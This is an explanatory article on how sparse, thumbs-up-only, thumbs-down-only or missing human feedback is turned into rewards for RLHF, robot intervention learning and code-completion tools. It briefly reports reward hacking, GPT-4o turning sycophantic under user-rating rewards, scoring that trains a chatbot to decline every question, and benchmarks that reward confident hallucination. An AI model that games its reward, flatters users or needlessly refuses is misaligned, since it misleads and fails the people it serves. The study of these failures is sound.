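# Sparse, yes-or-no and missing human feedback in machine learning: what a learner is trained to do when people flag only improvements or only failures

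## How a human judgement becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a group of methods for training machine-learning systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Engineers use it when people can recognise a good output, such as a helpful reply or a clear summary, but nobody can write down a rule for one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method's fame to the release of ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several stages in training most large language models.

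In the simplest setup, paid annotators judge every output they see. Feedback from a product's users is usually less complete. A chatbot might show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer, and the user may press one or neither. Some systems offer only one of the two buttons. The training system still has to handle the answers that nobody marked, and how it handles them affects what the finished model is good at.

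### The learner, the reward and the update

The learner is the system being trained, technically called a policy. Lambert defines a policy as a function from each situation to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, x, and the action is usually a whole answer, y. The policy π(y | x) gives every possible answer a probability, and training changes these probabilities. The software draws an answer at random according to them, so the same question can get different answers.

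A reward is a number attached to an output. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat that earns +1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. No instrument measures whether advice is good, and people cannot score every answer that a training run generates. So engineers collect a limited set of human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them and score the remaining answers. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe Lambert treats as canonical, the reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, then scored answers to 31,000 prompts during reinforcement learning.

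When the human labels are a plain yes or no, the reward model outputs a probability p that the label is yes, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

−[ℓ log p + (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p)]

where ℓ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Take a set of outputs that the reward model cannot tell apart, and let a fraction q of them carry a yes. The average loss is then lowest at exactly p = q. A reward model of this kind therefore learns how often the label "yes" appears in its data, and that equals how often the output is good only if the labels are a fair record of quality.

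*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes the true reward R*, which training ought to maximise but nobody has access to, from the proxy reward R, which training does maximise. Questions about sparse or one-sided feedback concern the gap between the two.

The update itself is simple to describe. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a plain account of it for ChatGPT: present a prompt, let the model write responses, rate them, then adjust the model so that higher-rated responses become likelier and lower-rated ones less likely. For one sampled answer, the change to the learner's parameters θ is

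Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer y more likely. The size of A determines how far the parameters move, and its sign determines whether y becomes more or less likely. According to Lambert, the popular algorithms all share this core and differ mainly in how they estimate A and how they keep each step from being too large.

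### Why training subtracts a baseline

Using the reward itself as A works badly when there are only a few samples. Suppose a judge scores answers out of ten, and the learner produces one answer that scores 7 and another that scores 9. Both scores are positive, so the update pushes up the probability of both answers. With few samples, it therefore mostly reinforces whatever answers the learner happened to produce. Over many samples, the answer that scored 9 would still be favoured, because it gets a larger push and probabilities must sum to one.

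The remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the learner's average reward for that prompt. An output's advantage is its reward minus this average. With a baseline of 8, the two answers' rewards of 7 and 9 become −1 and +1.

Subtracting a baseline b makes the update less noisy. It also leaves the expected update unchanged, provided b depends on the prompt and not on the particular answer. The baseline's average contribution is b · Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x), which equals b · Σ ∇π(y | x). Since the probabilities always add up to 1, that sum is the gradient of a constant, which is zero.

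The baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, the algorithm behind much early RLHF, trains yet another model to predict it, typically about as large as the learner. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The learner writes a group of answers to the same question, the reward model scores them all, and the group's average serves as the baseline. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation:

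A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The *DeepSeekMath* team sampled 64 answers per question. A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model of that name, reported groups of 16. Suppose an automatic checker passes 4 answers in a group of 16, giving them a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer passes, its advantage rises to about +3.87. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. He also describes a proposal to drop this step, which would make the model learn less from a hard question that one lucky attempt got right.

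This arithmetic has two important consequences when feedback is sparse. First, the update makes an answer with a reward of zero less likely if the other answers in its group average more than zero, because its advantage is then negative. Second, the group average requires a score for every answer, but a chatbot user normally sees only one of the sixteen. Such a method can therefore use human flags from a product only if a reward model, or some other rule, fills in the missing scores.

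### Why training stays near a reference model

A reward model is reliable on outputs like those it was trained on. A learner pushed hard enough towards high scores drifts into outputs unlike any that people judged, where the scores may mean very little. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes the bad case as language that scores highly with the reward model but is poor or even gibberish. This is usually called reward hacking. Lambert's list of symptoms includes repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer.

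The standard guard is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is an earlier version of the learner, usually the one from just before reinforcement learning began. Training then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average, over the learner's own answers, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows quickly when the learner gives substantial probability to answers that are very unlikely under the reference model. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, adds that the penalty helps stabilise learning when the reward model is noisy or misspecified.

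This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The ideal end point of training is therefore the reference model reweighted by the reward. If the reference model finds two answers equally likely and one scores a point higher, then with β = 1 the higher-scoring answer gets about 73% of their combined probability. With β = 0.1 it becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other. When β is small, small differences in score almost entirely determine which answers the model favours, even if those differences come from a mistake in converting feedback into numbers.

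Current practice varies in how much it relies on this penalty. The *DeepSeek-R1* team constrained the learner only loosely, setting the coefficient at 0.001 and replacing the reference model with the latest learner every 400 steps. Lambert reports that many reasoning runs have dropped the penalty. Those runs mostly learn from verifiers, automatic checks that pass or fail an output, and a verifier for arithmetic is harder to exploit than a model of human taste. The DeepSeek team seems to have made the same distinction. It refused to use learned reward models on reasoning tasks because of reward hacking. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, it used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, having found that longer exposure could also lead to reward hacking.

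### Three choices inside one phrase

Training on user feedback involves at least three decisions, and a team can change any one without changing the others.

Developers have to decide what to ask the people giving feedback. People can rate every output, for example from 1 to 5. They can mark only good outputs or improvements (positive-only feedback), or only failures (negative-only feedback). They can also compare two outputs and pick the better one (a pairwise preference). The question can differ even within one training run. For helpfulness, the DeepSeek-R1 reward model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers, with an earlier DeepSeek model judging them in place of a person. For safety, another reward model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled "safe" or "unsafe" on its own.

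Which outputs get feedback depends on who gives it. A contracted annotator works through a list that someone else drew up, while a user reacts when they feel like it. A person's judgement is what they would say about an output if asked and attentive. A flag is the mark they actually leave, and silence is the absence of any flag. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each part its own variable: Y* is the user's true preference, T records whether the user acts on it, and Y is what appears in the log. Where the only possible mark is a positive one, such as copying the text, Y = Y* × T. In the paper's example, people often copy a satisfying answer to a factual question but rarely copy a line of open conversation, however much they liked it. The log therefore reflects both what users like and when they tend to act on it, and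 how to interpret silence is a separate problem.

Professional labelling involves selection too. The DeepSeek team kept only those helpfulness pairs in which the two answers' average scores differed by more than one point, so the reward model was not trained on pairs with closer scores.

The last step is to convert the answers into numbers. This can lose information, as when Anthropic, in its early RLHF work, collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a binary signal for the reward model. The team also has to choose a default value for silence, and different choices can turn the same log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into different training data. A team could score a thumbs-up as 1 and everything else as 0. It could instead score a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0 and drop the unrated responses, or score them as +1 and −1 with silence at 0.

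The effect of the resulting signal also depends on its weight relative to other signals. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of its GPT-4o model, along with several other changes. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting the sycophancy.

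### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are good and 300 are bad. Users never praise a bad answer or complain about a good one, but they don't react to most answers. Their reaction rate, the probability that a user flags an answer of a given quality, is 10% for good answers and 40% for bad ones.

| | Good answers | Bad answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 70 | 0 | 70 |
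| Thumbs-down | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Silence | 630 | 180 | 810 |
| All answers | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Only 70 of the 190 flags (37%) are positive, although 70% of the chatbot's answers are good. A team that took the 37% on its dashboard as the success rate would wrongly conclude that the chatbot fails most of the time. A reward model that was trained only on the flagged answers and could not tell good from bad would also settle at p = 0.37.

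The log also depends on which buttons users are offered. With only a thumbs-up button, it would contain 70 flagged answers and 930 unflagged ones, and with only a thumbs-down button, 120 flagged and 880 unflagged. These figures generously assume that users' habits stay the same when a button disappears. If annotators rated every answer, the log would contain 700 answers rated good and 300 rated bad.

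Every flag in the table is correct. The 37% figure misstates how common good answers are, but not which answers are good. Whether that error does harm depends on how the training system uses the flags and the silences, since an update built on advantages responds to differences between scores, while a dashboard shows their level. So the same chatbot, with the same users and opinions, could be trained towards quite different ends. What does the learner maximise when people rate every answer, mark only improvements, mark only failures, or choose between two answers?

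## What a missing reaction tells the learner

In the worked example, 810 of the chatbot's 1,000 answers drew no reaction. Discarding them would lose some information. Users complained about 40% of the bad answers and praised 10% of the good ones, so an answer with no reaction is somewhat more likely to be good than one picked at random. If users praised freely and seldom complained, it would be less likely to be good.

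Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, use dog training to illustrate how the meaning of silence depends on the trainer. Many trainers reward good behaviour with treats and rarely punish, so the lack of a treat is a sign that the dog did something wrong, whereas silence from a trainer who only scolds is a sign that it did well. Engineers therefore need some idea of the trainer's habits before they can use silence as feedback.

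### A model of when people stay silent

Loftin and colleagues assume that the trainer has one correct action in mind for each situation. After the learner acts, the trainer judges whether the action was correct, and misjudges it with probability ε. If she believes it was correct, she stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise gives a reward. If she believes it was incorrect, she stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise gives a punishment. A trainer who never misjudges therefore rewards correct actions with probability 1 − μ+ and punishes incorrect ones with probability 1 − μ−.

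| Trainer's response | If the action was correct | If the action was incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) | ε(1 − μ+) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ−) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ−) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− | εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− |

In the bottom row, which covers silence, the first entry minus the second is (1 − 2ε)(μ+ − μ−). If the trainer judges correctly more than half the time, this difference is positive whenever μ+ is larger than μ−. Silence is therefore evidence that an action was correct when people are more likely to stay silent about a good action than about a bad one. When μ+ and μ− are equal, silence carries no information, however common it is.

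The ratio of the same two entries, L, measures how strong the evidence is. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an action was correct, given silence, are the odds beforehand multiplied by L. In the running example ε is 0, μ+ is 0.9 and μ− is 0.6, so L is 1.5. The odds start at 700 to 300, or 2.33, and rise to 3.5, which is a probability of 78%. The result changes with the buttons on offer:

| Buttons offered | Silent good answers | Silent bad answers | L | Chance that a silent answer is good |
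|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 630 | 180 | 1.5 | 78% |
| Thumbs-up only | 630 | 300 | 0.9 | 68% |
| Thumbs-down only | 700 | 180 | 1.67 | 80% |

Every row starts from a 70% chance that an answer is good. With only a thumbs-up button, silence is very weak evidence against an answer, because users praise so few of the good ones. A team that treated every answer without praise as bad would mislabel 630 good answers out of 930.

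Silence is also much weaker evidence than a flag. Suppose users with both buttons misjudge 5% of answers. A thumbs-up then multiplies the odds that an answer is good by 19, and a silence multiplies them by about 1.44, so it takes about eight silences to match one thumbs-up.

### How SABL and I-SABL use silence

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, introduced two algorithms built on this model. The simpler one, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), stores the probability that each possible action in a situation is the one the trainer wants. All actions start out equally likely. When a situation comes up, the learner takes the most probable action, and the trainer reacts or stays silent. SABL then multiplies each action's probability by how likely that reaction or silence would be if that action were the correct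 one, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

In the user studies, people trained a cartoon dog to run up, down, left or right towards approaching rats. Suppose the dog runs left while the learner still gives each direction a 25% chance of being correct, and the trainer stays silent. She usually rewards correct moves but seldom punishes wrong ones, with μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. The chance of silence is then 0.14 if left was correct and 0.86 if another direction was. The probability that left is correct falls to about 5%, and the probability for each of the other three directions rises to about 32%. With a trainer who has the opposite habits (μ+ = 0.9, μ− = 0.1), the probability for left would rise to 67%. If μ+ and μ− were equal, silence would leave all four probabilities at 25%.

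The weakness of SABL is that someone has to supply μ+ and μ− in advance. I-SABL, or Inferring SABL, estimates them from the training history by a standard method called expectation maximisation. It starts from a random guess at the target behaviour and alternates between two steps:

1. Taking the current guess as correct, it works out how well each possible pair of μ+ and μ− would explain the trainer's responses so far. Every pair between 0 and 1 starts out equally plausible.
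2. Using those plausibilities as weights, it picks a new best action for each situation, and repeats both steps until the guess stops changing.

After division by a common factor, the score that each action a receives in the second step is

ln((1 − ε)/ε) · (rewards for a − punishments for a) + β · (silences after a)

where β is the weighted average of ln L over all the pairs. If the history suggests that the trainer mostly rewards, β is negative and each silence counts against the action. If she mostly punishes, β is positive. Flags keep the same weight whatever her habits.

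Loftin and colleagues tested what happens when the assumed habits are wrong, using simulated trainers in a grid world with 192 possible target behaviours. The figures are the average number of steps before the algorithm identified the right one:

| Simulated trainer | SABL set to "balanced" | SABL set to "reward-focused" | SABL set to "punishment-focused" | I-SABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced: reacts to nearly everything | 46.7 | 67.3 | 65.6 | 44.4 |
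| Reward-focused: seldom punishes | 152.8 | 65.0 | failed in most runs | 68.7 |
| Punishment-focused: seldom rewards | 190.9 | failed in most runs | 51.3 | 76.2 |

The "balanced" setting makes SABL ignore silence, which more than doubled the time it needed with a one-sided trainer. Interpreting silence as the opposite of what the trainer meant was far worse, because the algorithm then took her silence after each mistake as approval. In most cases, I-SABL did nearly as well as SABL with the correct setting. I-SABL needed only about 15 flags on average from a punishment-focused trainer, compared with 54 from a reward-focused one, because an improving learner makes fewer mistakes for the punishment-focused trainer to flag and can learn from her silences. These results come from favourable conditions, because the simulated trainers followed exactly the model that the algorithms use.

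I-SABL also depends on the same situations recurring. Once flags establish the correct action in some of them, the algorithm can compare how often the trainer reacts to correct and incorrect actions there. A chatbot's log may not allow this comparison. The totals in the running example (70 thumbs-up, 120 thumbs-down and 810 silences) fit a chatbot with 700 good answers and one with only 300 equally well. With 300 good answers, users would be praising 23% of the good ones and complaining about 17% of the bad ones. Only 28% of the silent answers would then be good, compared with 30% of all answers, so silence would be slight evidence against an answer.

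### What human trainers actually did

Loftin and colleagues ran two studies with volunteers and a series of studies with paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A rat appeared every two seconds from one of twelve points, and the trainer could reward the dog being trained, punish it or do nothing. The researchers sorted sessions by whether the trainer reacted to more than half of the correct actions and whether the trainer reacted to more than half of the incorrect ones. The Mechanical Turk column adds up the first three studies of paid workers and covers only sessions in which the learner got at least half of the situations right.

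| Strategy | Usually reacts to | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Correct and incorrect actions | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | Correct actions only | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | Incorrect actions only | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | Neither | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The volunteers and the Mechanical Turk workers differed a great deal, probably in part because of how they were recruited. Some of the volunteers came from online dog-training communities, and in the first volunteer study people with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely to be reward-focused. The Mechanical Turk workers earned a bonus if their learner reached 90% accuracy, so they had a reason to give as much feedback as possible. Loftin, Peng and colleagues acknowledge in *Learning Something from Nothing* that this incentive may have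 affected the workers' strategies. Showing the learner as a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog made no significant difference.

Punishment-focused and inactive trainers were rare in both groups. The chatbot users in the running example, however, would count as inactive, since they don't react to most good answers or most bad ones. The counts are good evidence that people's habits vary, but a poor guide to the habits of people using a product, who haven't signed up to teach.

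Some trainers changed strategy partway through a session. In the first volunteer study, trainers kept to one strategy in 85% of sessions, and the most common change, in 7% of sessions, was from reward-focused to balanced. One participant began by rewarding every correct move, then rewarded only at random once the dog had improved, and ignored mistakes throughout. Her silence suggested a mistake at the start, but by the end it gave the learner almost no information. Neither SABL nor I-SABL allows for this, since both treat μ+ and μ− as fixed. Trainers also made mistakes, which Loftin and colleagues put at an average of 8.5% of flagged actions among the volunteers and 3.4% in the first Mechanical Turk study.

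The first volunteer study also compared SABL with two methods that treat rewards and punishments as +1 and −1, one ignoring silence and the other scoring it as zero. The learner mastered the whole task in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% and 19% with the numerical methods. This result is weak evidence about how to treat silence, because the researchers had set SABL to assume a balanced trainer, which made it ignore silence too. Its advantage must have come from how it handled the rewards and punishments.

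The second study, which compared SABL with I-SABL, is the better test. Most of its participants had dog-training experience. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. The two were about equally fast at getting half or three-quarters of the situations right, and I-SABL did better only after that. This would make sense if I-SABL first needs flags to work out the trainer's habits. The study was small, and 26 of its 43 users finished training at least one learner.

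### Telling teachers what silence will mean

A team could tell people how the system will interpret their silence, rather than infer their habits. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues) tried this with 26 volunteers who judged moves in Pac-Man. On average, the volunteers stayed silent on 30% of moves.

The learner in this experiment combined two sources. One was ordinary reinforcement learning from the game's score. The other was the teacher's verdicts, which the researchers turned into a probability that a move is good:

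C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Here Δ is the number of positive verdicts on that move minus the number of negative ones, and C is the assumed chance that a verdict is right, set at 0.7. One "correct" verdict gives the move a 70% probability of being right, and two give about 84%. The learner chose its moves by multiplying this probability by the one from reinforcement learning.

Every teacher played the game, judged a practice video and then judged two test videos under open-ended instructions: press "c" for a correct action and "b" for a bad one. The instructions left silence unexplained. The researchers then split the teachers into two groups of 13 and gave each group new instructions:

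- The "silence is good" group heard that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. They were to press "b" whenever it could have done better, and "c" only when they were sure it had made the best move.
- The "silence is bad" group heard that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. They were to press "c" when it played reasonably well, and "b" only when they were sure it had made a serious mistake.

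Both groups then judged mirror images of the test videos, so they rated the same moves again in what looked like a different game. The score for each set of verdicts is the learner's average over 1,000 training games. The learner gets 500 points for winning a game and loses 500 for dying.

| Source of the verdicts | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
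| People, open-ended instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

People given open-ended instructions did better than the simulated teacher. The simulated teacher had only one winning strategy and marked any departure from it as bad, even if it was another way to win, whereas people could approve of several good moves. People lost most of their advantage when they were instructed that silence means good, but instructing them that silence means bad made little difference.

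Cederborg and colleagues then varied how the learner interpreted silence. The learner did better when it counted silence as "good", both with verdicts from the open-ended sessions and with verdicts from teachers who had been told that silence would mean "bad". On its face, this suggests that people mean silence as mild approval whatever their instructions.

The researchers also give a less interesting explanation. They had made the videos by playing the game themselves, so the moves shown were better than random ones, which nearly always get Pac-Man killed. To test this effect, they trained one learner on data that labelled every move in the videos good and another on data that labelled every move bad. The first did significantly better, although neither data set contained any human judgement. Counting silence as "good" therefore helps on this task partly because it steers the learner towards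 moves that a competent player made. Similarly, most of the thumbs-up-only chatbot's answers that get no reaction are good because most of its answers are good.

The experiment therefore cannot show what the teachers meant by their silence. Cederborg and colleagues call for tests on other tasks, with different proportions of good and bad moves. They also suggest interpreting silence separately for each teacher, since it might mean "acceptable" from one person, "poor but not a disaster" from another and nothing from a third.

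### Supervisors who step in only when needed

Silence makes up most of the feedback when a person watches a robot or a self-driving car and takes over only if something goes wrong. An established method, HG-DAgger, trains the robot to imitate what the human did during takeovers and discards the rest. Three later methods also use the periods when the human didn't intervene, and each gives them a different meaning.

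Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, take non-intervention to mean that the robot's behaviour was good enough. Their method, EIL, learns a cost for each combination of situation and action. It pushes the cost below a threshold for the stretches the human let pass and above it for the last few steps before a takeover (15 in their driving experiments). During the takeover, the human's action must have a lower cost than any alternative.

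In a test on a model car learning a sharp right turn, EIL needed 311 steps of human driving before the car reliably avoided collisions, and HG-DAgger needed 223. But the car trained with HG-DAgger weaved, and its steering was about 60% jerkier. It had learned only from emergency recoveries, whereas the car trained with EIL had also learned from the smooth driving that nobody interrupted.

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, infer less from the absence of a human takeover. They give the robot a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, then use reinforcement learning to minimise takeovers. The human doesn't need to control the robot well, because the reward depends only on when she takes over. On real robot arms, the method reached 100% success at fitting a peg into a tight hole and 95% at unfolding a cloth, each within seven rounds of human supervision.

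The method requires people to step in more often when the robot is doing badly. Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated supervisors, some of whom stepped in when their own action was clearly better, while others stepped in at random. Robots with the first kind of supervisor scored higher on average, with 78 against 35 on a pen-turning task, 104 against 67 for a walking robot and 109 against 91 for a hopping one. Robots with random supervisors still learned something, possibly because the training data also included the periods when the supervisor was in control.

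A further problem, raised in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), is that several behaviours may avoid takeovers, and the robot may learn one that does not do the job. In the paper's experiments, RLIF performed well when takeovers were highly informative and worse as they became less informative.

The third method takes account of the human's effort and expectations. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, point out that a person is quicker to stop a robot arm near a glass jar than near a plastic one, and that she must decide before she sees what the robot will do. In their model, the probability of a takeover is

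Φ(value of her own action − value she expects from the robot − c)

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve and c is the effort of stepping in. If her own action would be one unit better than what she expects from the robot, she takes over 84% of the time when c is 0, but only 16% of the time when c is 2. On this account, silence shows that the expected improvement was not worth the trouble, which is a weaker claim than that the robot acted well.

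MILE trains the robot's policy together with a second network that estimates what the person expects from the robot. In a study with ten people, who intervened about 30–40% of the time, the model predicted interventions better than a standard neural network or a rule that always predicted no intervention.

### When the supervisor is not paying attention

All these interpretations assume that somebody was watching. In the silence model, inattention pushes μ+, μ− and L towards 1. Continuing to use the old value of L then misleads the learner, especially when silences add up. Suppose the thumbs-down-only version of the chatbot gives ten users the same answer and none of them complains. Multiplying the odds by 1.67 ten times raises the probability that the answer is good from 70% to 99.7%. If none of the ten read it, the probability should have stayed at 70%.

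Each robot method fails differently. If nobody notices a failure, EIL labels it good enough and trains the robot to repeat it. RLIF gives the unnoticed failure a reward of 0, the same as a perfect step. If the supervisor takes over late, RLIF applies the penalty after the original mistake, although reinforcement learning can carry some of it back to earlier steps. MILE can represent a supervisor who stays silent because she trusts the robot, but Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that her picture of the robot is accurate, and the model cannot represent someone who has looked away. They also note that people sometimes wait to see whether the robot will recover, which a model based only on the current moment misses.

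Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured the damage from late interventions in a driving simulator with human supervisors. Some delays occurred naturally, when supervisors failed to react in time or waited to see whether the car would correct itself. The researchers also asked supervisors to tolerate larger errors as the car improved, to imitate growing trust.

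On a busy four-lane highway, cars trained with EIL, which assumes that uninterrupted driving is good, crashed or left the road in every run. Cars trained with HG-DAgger, which does not learn from silence, did so in 85% of runs. Zhu and colleagues attribute EIL's failures to its assumption, which led to an "overly optimistic" estimate of risk. EIL's cars were also the fastest in the comparison. Zhu and colleagues had allowed for late reactions by not counting the 30 steps before a takeover as good driving. But on a roundabout and at an intersection, EIL's crash rates were slightly lower than HG-DAgger's, so delayed takeovers do not always make learning from silence harmful.

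In their own method, LfDI, supervisors rate afterwards how late each takeover came, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to an unavoidable crash. LfDI uses these ratings to rank stretches of driving by risk. A stretch that provoked a takeover ranks as riskier than one that an equally or more alert supervisor let pass. This cut the highway crash rate to 34%. When the researchers replaced the ratings with the level of tolerance supervisors had been asked to show, the rate rose to 58%, which suggests that much of the benefit came from knowing how attentive supervisors had actually been.

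Even an attentive supervisor's silence is hard to interpret. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed logs from eight people supervising a simulated robot and found that they tended to take over when its progress had stalled. If people respond to a run of poor progress, their silence at any single step gives little information about that step. Takeovers were also unreliable, because the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections.

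Ordinary drivers are even less consistent. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that a driver will correct an assistance system in a few curves and leave it alone in similar ones. They therefore built a speed controller that learns separately for each stretch of road, and tested it with 43 drivers in a simulator. The share of driving time with an active intervention fell from 55% to 23%, and 34 of the drivers were more satisfied with this controller than with the standard version. However, it also learned from accidental interventions, and drivers found the resulting changes hard to undo. The researchers propose collecting data over several drives and changing the speed only where a driver intervenes consistently.

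## What score a missing reaction is given, and when the score matters

A team that has decided what a missing reaction probably means must still choose a default score for it. Almost any score works in some settings, but in others the score can determine whether the finished system attempts every question or none.

### A case where the default is harmless

Suppose annotators judge all 1,000 of the chatbot's answers, and each task ends after one answer. One team asks them to mark the good answers, and scores a mark as 1 and silence as 0. A second team asks them to mark the bad answers, and scores a mark as −1 and silence as 0. Because the annotators judge every answer, silence means "bad" for the first team and "good" for the second. Each answer's score is therefore one point lower for the second team than for the first.

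This difference has no effect on what the learner is trained to do. Adding a constant c to every score changes the expected reward from E[r] to E[r] + c, whatever the learner does, so the same policy is best under both scorings. The average that serves as the baseline also moves by c, which leaves every advantage as it was:

| Scoring | Good answer | Bad answer | Average | Advantage of a good answer | Advantage of a bad answer |
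|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the good answers | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| Mark the bad answers | 0 | −1 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| Mark both | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | +0.6 | −1.4 |

Without a baseline, the two teams' expected updates are still equal, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does not change them. But the individual updates differ, because the first team's learner changes only after good answers and the second team's only after bad ones. The penalty for moving away from the reference model also makes no difference, because the shift multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, exp(c/β), which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

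In the last row of the table, the gap between good and bad is two points instead of one, so the change is more than a shift. The answers keep their order, but the reward counts for twice as much against any other reward in the mix and against the reference-model penalty, as if the team had halved β. GRPO removes this difference when it divides by the standard deviation.

The argument holds only if every possible output receives the constant exactly once. This condition fails if the learner has an option whose score does not change, if it can affect how many scores it collects, if the team discards some outputs, or if people leave some outputs unjudged.

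### Learners that can decline to act

A code-completion tool can show the programmer a suggestion or show nothing. A score of 0 seems natural for showing nothing, since the programmer then has nothing to accept or reject. With that score, two ways of scoring suggestions that were interchangeable in the previous case train the tool towards opposite extremes. If an accepted suggestion scores 1 and a rejected one 0, showing a suggestion is never worse than showing nothing, so training favours showing one even when it is unlikely to be accepted. If an accepted suggestion scores 0 and a rejected one −1, showing a suggestion is never better than showing nothing, so training favours showing nothing.

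Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the makers of the code editor Cursor dealt with this. Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and handled over 400 million requests a day at the time. Their illustration gives an accepted suggestion 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and an empty screen 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

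0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the learner does best by showing only suggestions above that threshold. More generally, if acceptance scores a, rejection scores −b and showing nothing scores s, the threshold is (s + b)/(a + b). If acceptance and rejection are one point apart, lowering both by some amount raises the threshold by the same amount.

A programmer who ignores a Cursor suggestion and keeps typing gives no explicit feedback. Cursor's reward depends on whether the user accepted the suggestion, so a missing reaction scores −0.25 if Cursor showed a suggestion and 0 if it did not.

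An alternative is to leave the learner unchanged and filter its output. GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, did this in 2022 with a small separate model that used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. It hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Jackson and colleagues preferred to train the main model not to produce poor suggestions. Their reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code, which the illustration leaves out. Their model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the reduction came from suggestions they would have rejected.

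The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot that can decline to answer. Suppose that 500 of the running example's 1,000 questions are easy and 500 are hard, and that the chatbot answers 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones well. If it attempts them all, it gives 700 good answers, as before.

| Score for good / bad / declined | Average score on easy questions | Average score on hard questions | Best policy | Result |
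|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Answer everything | 700 good, 300 bad |
| 0.75 / −0.25 / 0 | 0.65 | 0.25 | Answer everything | 700 good, 300 bad |
| 0.25 / −0.75 / 0 | 0.15 | −0.25 | Answer only easy questions | 450 good, 50 bad, 500 declined |
| 0 / −1 / 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | Decline everything | 1,000 declined |

In every row, a good answer scores one point more than a bad one, and the judgements stay the same. The team has only changed how those two scores compare with the score for declining.

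### Tests that score "I don't know" as a mistake

Most tests of language models use the scoring in the table's first row. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring helps explain why models hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they checked give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

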